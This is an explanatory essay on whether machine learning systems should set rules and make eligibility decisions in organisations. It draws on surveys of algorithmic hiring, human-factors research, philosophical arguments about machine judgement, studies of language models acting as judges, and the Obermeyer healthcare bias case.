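# Should machine learning systems set rules and decide who is eligible in organisations?

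## What is decided when a rule is set or a person is judged eligible?

Employers choose whom to hire, promote and dismiss, public agencies choose who receives a benefit, and lenders and universities choose whom to accept. Most of these organisations follow rules, written or unwritten, and for decades they have handed parts of the work to software. Much of the newer software is machine learning, which developers fit to data so that its decisions follow patterns in past records rather than rules the developers wrote. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also machine learning. People disagree about how much of this work such systems should do, and especially about whether they should set the rules and decide who qualifies.

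### Four tasks

Rule-setting means deciding the goal, the criteria and the cut-off by which cases will be judged. An employer hiring salespeople, for example, has to decide what the job is for, what makes a good applicant and how good an applicant must be. Somebody or something then compares each applicant with the rule to make an eligibility decision, which settles whether a particular person meets the standard and so gains or loses a role, benefit or right. The employer then has to carry out the decision, by sending a rejection email or booking an interview, and monitor the people it hires for breaches, such as inventing orders.

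Products on the market do not keep these tasks separate. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers about software that takes over some of a manager's work. It sorts fifteen uses of such software into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. "Evaluating" includes both setting workers' targets, which is rule-setting, and sanctioning poor performance, which combines judging a case with carrying out the result. A monitoring tool's task can also change without any change to its code, as when a manager attaches a penalty to the work speeds it logs.

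Setting a rule and judging who is eligible are still worth keeping apart because they go wrong in different ways. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan borrow a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who write on algorithms and discrimination. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker applies the rule unevenly, or because the rule has no good reason behind it. The chapter's example of the second is a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach applies the rule with perfect consistency, but the rule is useless, and judging each runner's sneakers more carefully would not produce a faster team.

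Some rules take almost no judgement to apply. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on conversations with more than 30 employers. Its chapter *Key findings* describes what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds a qualification that the job requires. Applicants can answer only yes or no, and software filters out those who give the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as a "decision" in the legal sense, because the software enforces a static rule and evaluates nothing. The filtering still settles whether an applicant is eligible, but the employer chose the criterion earlier, when it wrote the question.

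### From a record to a score to a decision

Most of what employers look for can't be reduced to a yes/no question, so they use scores. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the usual process. The applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system analyses the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and may then score or rank it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while applicants who score below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at their application.

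A developer uses records of past cases to train a model to turn a CV into a number. Suppose the employer has records of several hundred past salespeople, showing what each application contained and whether the person reached the sales quota in the first year. Reaching the quota is the target, the measurable outcome that the developer trains the model to predict as a stand-in for what the employer wants. A training program searches for the weights that, when applied to the old applications, most closely reproduce the known outcomes.

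Logistic regression, an old and fairly simple method, computes a sum. For example, a model might start at −2, add 0.5 for each year of sales experience, and add 1 for a pass in a skills test. An applicant with four years and a pass gets −2 + 2 + 1 = 1. An applicant with one year and no pass gets −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. These sums are log-odds, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−sum)) turns into probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.18 that the applicants will reach the quota. Larger models replace this short sum with millions or billions of fitted numbers that nobody can read in the same way, but an employer can use their output just as it would use the 0.73.

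*Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, a chapter of online teaching material, explains that a score function becomes a classifier (something that sorts cases into yes and no) once someone applies a threshold, often 0.5. With that threshold, an employer accepts an applicant who scores 0.73 and rejects one who scores 0.18. Nothing in the data requires 0.5. An employer with 200 places may set the threshold so that 200 applicants score above it, and one that is especially worried about bad hires may set it higher, which is a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

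In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a sales job, and 200 of them meet the employer's standard. A model accepts 200 applicants, of whom 150 meet the standard.

| | Meet the standard | Do not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Model rejects | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model wrongly rejects 50 people and wrongly accepts 50, so it gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that rejected everybody would get 800 right. But the model picks 150 people who meet the standard, while a lottery for the 200 places would pick only 40 on average.

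One accepted applicant in four falls short, and one qualified applicant in four goes home with nothing. These two errors look very different to the employer. The 50 wrongly accepted people will show up in the sales figures before long. The 50 wrongly rejected people go and work somewhere else, and unless the employer deliberately checks, its records will never show that it made a mistake. (Real employers do not have the table. It assumes that someone knows who truly meets the standard, including among the people whom the employer never hired.)

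### Who made the rule?

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three forms of automation, and each of them gives a different answer.

An organisation can take rules that people have already written and turn them into code, without using machine learning. Benefits agencies do this with their eligibility policies, and employers do it with minimum qualifications. The rules are usually made by people with the authority to make them, but the legal scholar Danielle Citron found that written policies are often too imprecise to code as they stand, so programmers fill the gaps and end up making policy themselves. The code also fixes in advance which facts can count. In one system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver, the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee.

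Where people have been deciding by informal judgement, there is no written rule to code. Developers can instead collect past cases and the decisions people made in them, and fit a model that reaches similar decisions. The chapter's example is essay grading. In effect, all the teachers whose grades went into the training data wrote the rule, though none of them set out to. The model copies their results but not necessarily their reasons. A model that gives higher grades for sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers quite well, because better writers tend to use more of it, even if the model doesn't assess whether the essay is logical or true.

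The chapter calls the remaining form predictive optimisation, which means deciding about people using a rule learned from data to predict a target as accurately as possible. It needs neither a written policy nor past judgements to copy. In the chapter's example of college admissions, a committee traditionally argues about how much achievements, character and special circumstances should count. Under predictive optimisation, the college trains a model on past students' records, predicts each applicant's grade average and admits the highest scorers. The argument is then largely about whether grades are the right target, because the fitting procedure sets the weights once the target is chosen.

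People chose the target, the records and the threshold, while the fitting procedure determined how much each detail of an application counts. A detail can therefore count against an applicant without anyone at the college having believed, or even considered, that it should. According to the chapter, people could also apply such a rule by hand. If a lender printed the learned rule on a card for its clerks, people would make every eligibility decision, but they would be applying a rule mostly set by a machine.

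Real products mix these forms. The recruitment tools described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of its 2026 report, commonly produce a "fit" score. The recruiter sets weights for qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and an algorithm scores each candidate from written answers and skills tests. The recruiter decides how much resourcefulness matters, but the algorithm largely decides which answers count as resourceful. A language model that ranks CVs against a job advert is even harder to classify. The employer writes the instruction in ordinary words, but how the model applies "strong communicator" depends on its training, which its developer probably did not design with this employer's job in mind.

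### How many employers use such systems?

Estimates of how many organisations use such systems vary a lot, mainly because surveys count different things. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States 90% said yes, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, and the tools need not involve AI. The survey is also about managing staff, not hiring them.

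Narrower questions produce lower figures. The figure for evaluation tools is 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan, though about 90% in the United States. Across all six countries, only 14% of managers reported a tool for sanctioning poor performance. According to a study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025) in Euronews, a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions traditionally made by managers.

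SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, surveyed human resources professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of their organisations, 39% used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources. The common uses were routine, such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. These figures are rough, because SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers and gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Use will probably grow. In a 2025 Institute of Student Employers survey cited by the ICO, 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

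None of this shows how often the tool decides and how often it only advises, and the surveys are nearly useless for finding out. In MyPerfectResume's 2026 survey, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers said that AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports another 2026 survey, by the résumé company Resume Genius, in which 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap. A further 19% in the Resume Genius survey said that AI screens out some candidates "using rules set by humans", and an employer in that group could truthfully have told MyPerfectResume that AI rejects candidates automatically before any human review.

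The ICO's evidence is more useful because it looked at what employers did with the tools, although the employers were volunteers, so it cannot give a national percentage. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice they were using them to make decisions with no meaningful human involvement. In its case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, so red candidates are in effect rejected on the software's judgement.

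Suppose the sales employer's recruiters read the 200 applications that the model favours and reject the other 800 in bulk. The model then advises on the 200 but decides the outcome for the 800. The recruiters have a fair chance of catching the 50 people whom the model wrongly favoured, but nobody reads the applications of the 50 it wrongly rejected.

### The two positions

One position is that machines should do monitoring and repetitive work, while people set rules and decide who is eligible. The mathematician Chris Budd, in *Machine learning* (2018), asked whether using machine learning to vet job applications could be justified and concluded that the answer "must be no". Many of the professionals in SHRM's survey wrote that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. California adopted part of this view in 2026 with a law that forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems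 when they fire or discipline workers (ITPro, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*). Those who hold the position in full would keep people in charge of the criteria as well as the individual cases.

The opposing position is that human judgement is not worth protecting. People judging the same case disagree, take a long time, and often predict less accurately than a model. Where a machine learning system does better than the people it replaces, supporters of this position would let it decide who qualifies, and some would let it shape the rule too. They argue that insisting on human judgement harms both the employer and the qualified applicants whom a tired or inconsistent recruiter turns away.

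## Does skill at vigilance and repetition make a machine fit to decide?

The idea that machines should keep watch while people judge is based on giving each the work they do better. Psychologists and engineers developed this division of labour between the 1940s and the 1980s, mostly for radar rooms, cockpits and industrial control rooms. They had a strong case for having machines keep watch, but a weaker one for leaving judgement to people, because it depended on what machines could do at the time.

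### What people and machines do well

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators missed more signals the longer they stayed on watch, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a clock-like dial for two hours. Its pointer jumped forward one step at a time, and they had to report the occasional double jump. Detection dropped by about 10 percent after half an hour and then fell more slowly until the end of the session. According to Noyes's short history of this research, people also took longer to notice the double jumps. Breaks, shorter shifts and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped briefly.

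Psychologists call this kind of work vigilance, which means watching for rare signals over a long time. A few lines of code that compare each jump with the one before would catch every double jump, in the second hour as well as the first. An employer looking for a few invented orders among thousands of genuine ones has a similar reason to use software, provided somebody can describe invented orders or give examples of them.

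In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed machines as better than people at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, doing many things at once, and holding information briefly before erasing it. It listed people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact from a large memory, reasoning from examples to general conclusions, and exercising judgement.

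Fitts's list only claimed that people surpassed the machines of 1951. Several of the human advantages it listed have since become doubtful, including inductive reasoning, because machine learning consists of drawing general patterns from examples. Newer lists also go out of date. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, which calls the question a "moving target", drew on 30 case studies. One involved a life insurance system that could not tell whether a patient took an anti-nausea drug because of chemotherapy or morning sickness. A current language model that had the rest of the patient's notes would usually get this right.

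Fitts listed repetition and judgement as separate skills, and being good at one is no evidence of being good at the other. A program that never tires may still be useless at picking salespeople. But eligibility decisions often need both at once, because somebody who reads 1,000 applications has to judge each one. The task differs a little from Mackworth's, since his signals were rare and one applicant in five was qualified in the invented sales example. Still, reading the seven-hundredth application is on the machine's side of the list because it is repetitive and on the human side because it takes judgement, so the employer can't use the list to decide who should read it.

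### Automating part of a task

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automated systems, proposed a finer division of tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice and the action, they used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

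On this scale, the sales employer's model works at about level 5 for the 200 applicants it favours, because a recruiter may refuse its suggestion. It is also formally at level 5 for the 800 whom recruiters reject in bulk, but in practice it works closer to level 7.

Parasuraman and his colleagues were warier of automating the choice than of automating the earlier stages, especially where the system is imperfect and mistakes have serious consequences. In hiring, though, the analysis already determines much of the choice. Once software has ranked 1,000 applicants, an employer with 200 places has little left to decide unless it is willing to depart from the ranking. None of the four stages covers rule-setting, because they all deal with a case under a goal that somebody has already fixed.

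Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine in case it fails. She drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a motivated person can't keep up this vigilance for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Operators also get out of practice, so the person who has to take over in an emergency may not have done the job by hand for months. Both problems get worse as the machine gets better, because failures become rarer.

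The next step in Bainbridge's argument matters more for decisions about people. An organisation may install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster. Its staff then can't check the decisions by redoing them, and can only ask whether each one looks acceptable. A division of labour meant to relieve people of monitoring can leave them doing little else. If the organisation bought the system because it distrusted its staff's judgement, it is also strange to rely on that judgement to catch the system's mistakes.

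One option is for people to make the decision themselves and use the machine only for the earlier stages. The machine's skill at repetition is not a good enough reason to divide the work this way.

### Two arguments for a human decision

People who want a human to decide give two arguments and often fail to distinguish them. The argument from ability is that machines lack judgement and will therefore decide badly. The argument from authority is that nobody should give machines such decisions, even if they would decide correctly.

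The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a careful version of the argument from ability in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for what computers do, including both calculation and the pattern-finding of machine learning. He used "judgement" for thought that is accountable to the world itself. People with judgement care whether their description of a situation is true, take responsibility for acting on it, and drop it when it does not fit. Smith thought that existing methods were not leading to machines with judgement, however good they became at reckoning, though he did not claim that no machine could ever have it.

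The caregiver assessment in which a human assessor recorded an amputee as having no foot problems is a good test of the idea. Anyone exercising judgement would see that the question had stopped making sense, but an assessor's capacity for judgement doesn't help the applicant if the job doesn't allow them to use it.

The best-known argument from authority comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He adds, in a passage Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, that they may even get some of these right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

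The book also distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary from an American social science council, deciding is computation, which people can program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. "Deciding" is much narrower here than in "eligibility decision". Comparing a score of 0.73 with a threshold of 0.5 is deciding, while settling what a sales job is for is choosing. The distinction therefore supports human rule-setting more directly than human judgement of every case. But Weizenbaum's examples, judges and psychiatrists, deal with individual cases, so he evidently thought that some of those call for choosing too.

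Weizenbaum himself did not separate a computer's ability to decide from its authority to decide. The passage that Berry quotes ends by saying that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", so people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument is about ability, and the word "now" allows that it may not always hold. His critics also confused the two. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought one of the book's main points was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) complained in reply that McCarthy had misread what the book was mainly about.

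Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) gives a reason that depends less on what machines can do. It discusses Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics from explicit theory. Unless there is a bug, a user who thinks Mathlab's answer is wrong must disagree with a particular mathematical theory, and people can argue about theories. But governments and managers also relied on huge patchworks of programming tricks with no such theory behind them. According to the article, "no human is any longer responsible" for the output of these programs (quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, 2023), and nobody has a basis for challenging it.

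This objection doesn't apply equally to all software. An applicant can see that the small hiring model adds 0.5 for each year of sales experience, and can argue that 0.5 is too high. A model with billions of fitted numbers is much closer to Weizenbaum's patchwork.

### Language models in the role of judge

Courts are a good place to test the argument from ability, because judges apply rules but also have to notice when a rule fits a case badly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The file portrays the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agrees with precedent or departs from it, which makes four versions of the case. A decision-maker who sticks strictly to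 the law should take account of the precedent but not of how the defendant is portrayed.

GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how the defendant was portrayed, as law students had in the earlier experiment. The portrayal did sway the professional judges, and precedent constrained them less. Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

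The chatbot Claude drafted their post about the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), and they lightly edited it. The post suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but the experiment can't establish that. It shows only that a number of prompts failed on one model, which OpenAI released in 2024. The results for the human judges are rough too, because the 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight per version.

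It is also unclear whether the result counts for or against the machine. If a defendant's likeable character has no bearing on guilt, the judges made a mistake that GPT-4o avoided, but GPT-4o missed something if good judges soften the law when it would produce an injustice. Posner and Saran admit that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment on "choice of law", the question of which place's law governs a dispute. Participants had to say whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. But the researchers counted any departure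 from the law as an error, and they conceded that where the law sets a flexible standard, a judge may depart from its surface reading on purpose. The question was also narrow and technical, so a perfect score on it is little evidence of how well a model would decide a messy case.

Posner thinks the models' consistency may be a weakness. He pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. But the reason not to appoint students may be that they lack experience of courts, clients and consequences. A model's formalism does not show that it shares students' other shortcomings.

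Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and circumstances more directly. Across six experiments with short invented cases and about 50,000 decisions, they compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models did not balance law against justice, and they varied less than the people did. This is the best evidence here for the argument from ability, because it covers several models and concerns the skill in dispute, which is the discretion to weigh facts that the rule did not foresee.

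Other work that seems to require judgement gives the opposite impression. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that contracts students ask, then compared human and AI answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, against 12% of the human ones. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that Posner also had ChatGPT grade a contracts exam that he had already marked. He gave it little guidance, but its grades correlated highly with his.

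Grading is close to an eligibility decision, and explaining an ambiguous point of law takes much of what people ordinarily mean by judgement, so it is no longer credible that machines can't do such work. Still, answering a student is different from deciding a person's case, and a model's grades aren't necessarily right because they match one professor's. It is still credible that the models tested so far tend to follow a rule in cases where people would bend it. An employer might count that as a defect or as the reason for buying the system. A developer could change this tendency by training a model differently, and nobody has shown that this would fail.

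Smith could reply that none of these tests measures judgement, because a system might get every answer right without caring whether any of them was true. That may be true. If this lack of care leads to bad decisions in unusual cases, experiments with such cases should reveal it, and better machines may overcome it. If it never affects a decision, anyone defending Smith's objection has to explain why it matters to the person judged, and is then making an argument from authority.

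### What the argument from authority still needs

The argument from authority applies even if the machine is right, so better machines do not defeat it. Posner ended up relying on this argument in his lecture. When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People have no special skill at flipping coins, so he can't have meant that the human would do it better.

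He wanted someone to argue with, which is close to Weizenbaum's complaint of 1972. The report's term for this is answerability, which means being someone who can be asked for the reasons for a decision and held to them. But elsewhere in his lecture, Posner objects that the reasons AI judges give may not be what produced their decisions. He also objects that they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, which differs from how judges actually decide. If this second objection is right, human judges' stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to their decisions. One could answer that judges can still be criticised, overruled or removed, whatever their real reasons. But this answer depends on what other people can do to a judge, so someone could reply that people could also hold an organisation answerable for its machine.

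Legal scholars disagree about whether supporters or opponents of AI judges bear the burden of proof. Kieffaber (2026) addresses textualists, who hold that a law means what its words ordinarily mean. He argues that textualists who prize predictability have no ground for refusing an AI judge, and that those who object for moral reasons must explain those reasons in full. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) places the burden on supporters of language models. It argues that anyone, or any computer, can produce the words of a ruling, but that something more makes it a legitimate act of interpretation, and that these supporters have no plausible account of what that is.

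Weizenbaum's book did not settle the matter. The AI researcher Bruce Buchanan wrote in a 1976 review, reposted by Fujita (2023), that readers are largely left to work out whether its claims are true. One of the gaps that matter most for organisations is which decisions the argument covers, and anyone defending it has to say. It can hardly cover all of them, since few people would insist that a human check whether an applicant ticked "yes" to holding a driving licence. It is also not obvious that choosing someone for a sales job belongs in the same category as deciding a criminal trial.

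The defender also has to justify the additional errors wherever the machine is more accurate. Suppose the sales employer's recruiters would fill 130 of the 200 places with qualified applicants, while the model would fill 150. Leaving the decision to the recruiters would then give twenty more places to people who don't meet the standard and turn away twenty more people who do. Weizenbaum's phrase about bases that no human should accept does not explain what those twenty qualified applicants get in return.

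Decision-makers also get their authority from different sources. A judge's authority comes from a constitution and an appointment, and a benefits officer's comes from legislation, so it makes sense to ask whether either may delegate it to a machine. A private employer is mostly free to choose staff by methods nobody voted for, including a manager's hunch. An objection to an employer's use of a machine therefore has to rest on a claim the applicant has, such as a claim to a hearing or an explanation, rather than on the source of the employer's authority.

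## Can a model learn who is qualified?

In the invented sales example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified because they met the standard the employer had set, which was 100% of the sales quota. If the employer had set it at 120%, fewer of the same applicants would have been qualified, although nothing about them would have been different. Being qualified depends on a standard somebody has chosen, so a model can't detect it as a fact about the applicant alone, as it might with height.

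The employer's records show how much each person sold and who left when, but not how much is enough. Someone has to decide that, even for standards that seem purely factual. A bus driver must be able to see the road, for example, but the bus company still has to decide how blurred a number plate may look to a driver before it turns them away.

A model trained on past hiring decisions learns the standard people used to make them, but those decisions can't show whether the employer should keep that standard. A model trained to predict an outcome such as sales only estimates how likely each applicant is to meet a standard set by the employer and the developer. They set it in several steps, most of which look like routine technical work.

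### Choosing the target

An employer may want good salespeople, but its database doesn't record who is good, so somebody has to choose a recorded measure to stand in for it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists typical targets in hiring, such as how much a sales representative sells, whether a flight attendant is still in the job after a year, and how highly clients rate a tutor. Each leaves something out. A salesperson can beat the quota while being rude to customers and unhelpful to colleagues, which may eventually lose the company more sales than that person makes. Students' ratings of their teachers are well known to be biased.

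One remedy is to combine several outcomes. Suppose the employer wants hires who meet the sales quota and stay for two years, and a model has estimated the chance of each outcome for two applicants.

| | Chance of meeting the quota | Chance of staying two years | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.7 on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Applicant B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

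With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, and B scores 0.70. If the employer puts a weight of 0.7 on sales and 0.3 on staying, A scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and B scores 0.62. The two tie when the weight on sales is 0.625. More data would make the four probabilities more reliable, but the employer would still have to decide whether the weight on sales should be above or below 0.625.

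The weight depends on what the employer wants from its staff. If it wants only money, a good way to choose the weight is to calculate it from what a sale earns and what it costs to replace someone who leaves. An employer that also cares about keeping a team together or giving people steady work would need a different weight, which it couldn't calculate from its accounts alone.

Adding the two chances together is a further choice. An employer that needs a salesperson who does both things would instead use the chance of both, which is 0.32 for A and 0.45 for B if the outcomes are independent.

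The problem is harder for colleges, which may want academic ability, leadership, unusual experience and a contribution to campus life, and may also want to consider need. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the usual approach is to combine these criteria into a single target, which quickly becomes unwieldy and which people rarely debate properly.

### When cost stood in for need

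The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American healthcare, where hospitals and insurers used commercial algorithms to pick patients for programmes that gave them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, using 2013 to 2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically put forward patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

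The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. This looked reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more and insurers keep careful records of costs. The predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

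Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including obstacles to getting care and lower trust in doctors. Because of this cost gap, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill there. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

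The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race would have changed nothing. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have helped either, because Black patients' costs really were lower.

The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target, which is the outcome a model predicts. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, and a sensible person could have defended any of the targets. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

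Although this case is usually described as a technical mistake with a technical fix, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the possibility that the health system simply wanted to save money. If so, cost was a good target and the problem was the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues write that reducing costs was at least part of the programme's purpose. Replacing cost with a better measure of need doesn't settle whether a hospital should send its nurses to the sickest patients or the most expensive ones.

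### Labels and inputs

Once the sales employer has a target, the developer has to label past staff as successes or failures. Most cases are easy, but some require a judgment. If a dozen people missed the quota in a year when they took parental leave, the developer can count them as failures, scale up their sales to a full year, or leave them out. Counting them as failures will tend to make the model give lower scores to applicants with similar CVs. The developer faces a similar question about someone whose manager gave them a hopeless sales territory. Using managers' ratings as labels leaves these decisions to the managers, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that managers' ratings reflect race and gender biases.

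The people the employer turned away have no label. Wang and colleagues report that HireVue, a company that sells hiring software, trains its models on people its client has already hired, who are far from a random sample of applicants. If the sales employer has never hired anyone without a degree, its records can't show whether such people sell well. It could find out by hiring some of them on trial. Whether this is worth the money depends partly on the commercial return and partly on what the employer owes to people it has always rejected unseen.

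The developer also has to choose the inputs. Suppose people who live far from the office tend to leave sooner. Including applicants' home addresses would then make the prediction of who stays more accurate, but it would also count against people who can't afford to live nearby. A developer who aimed only for accuracy would include the addresses, but measuring accuracy can't determine whether the employer should hold someone's address against them. Leaving addresses out may make little difference if the locations of applicants' previous jobs give the model nearly the same information.

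Wang and colleagues imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low enough predicted risk of an accident. Neighbourhood and wealth strongly predict accidents, so the system favours teenagers from rich areas, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Most people would find this policy absurd even if accidents fell.

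### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that an applicant will meet the standard, G the employer's gain from a good hire and L its loss from a bad one. Hiring the applicant is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If rejecting them is worth nothing, the employer should hire when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L/(G + L).

If a bad hire costs as much as a good hire brings in, the threshold is 0.5. If a bad hire costs three times as much, the threshold is 0.75. The applicant who scored 0.73 in the earlier example gets the job under the first threshold but not the second, on the same evidence.

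The formula assigns no loss to a rejection. That is roughly right for the employer, but wrong for a qualified applicant who needed the job. If the formula also includes a loss M for each rejected applicant who would have met the standard, the threshold becomes L/(G + L + M). With L at three times G and M at twice G, it falls from 0.75 back to 0.5. Most employers would leave M out, and so decide that the applicant's loss doesn't matter to them.

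A model can estimate p from data, but somebody has to choose G, L and M, and people disagree about them. Wang and colleagues write that for most uses of such systems there is no consensus on how to weigh wrongful acceptances against wrongful rejections.

Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar problem called inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In the threshold formula, the developer likewise reports p and the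 employer chooses the other values.

Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, showed why the division is less clean than Jeffrey hoped. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which borderline growths to count as cancerous. Counting more of them raises the risk of making a harmless chemical look dangerous, but lowers the risk of making a dangerous one look harmless. The pathologists have to make this choice before anyone can calculate a probability, so the probability already depends on a value judgement.

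Labelling the salesperson who missed her quota during parental leave requires judgment, like labelling a borderline slide. If the developer labels her a failure, p falls for applicants who resemble her, and the manager who later chooses G and L sees only the lower p. So p depends partly on the developer's values as well as the data.

p is still more than an opinion, because the developer can test how much it depends on the labels. The developer can fit the model twice, with the borderline cases labelled each way. If the same applicants rank highest both times, the choice of label made little difference. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar comparison of prediction targets and found that the choice of target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. An employer can learn from such a test that it has a value judgement to make and roughly how much depends on it, but the employer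 still has to make that judgement.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to predictive optimisation, and argue that even careful developers cannot remove them by better engineering without giving up what makes the approach attractive. Two of the objections are that targets fail to match goals and that the training data don't match the people being judged. The team searched 387 news reports, academic papers and other documents, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimisation, and studied eight of the most consequential, including HireVue's hiring software and the COMPAS tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

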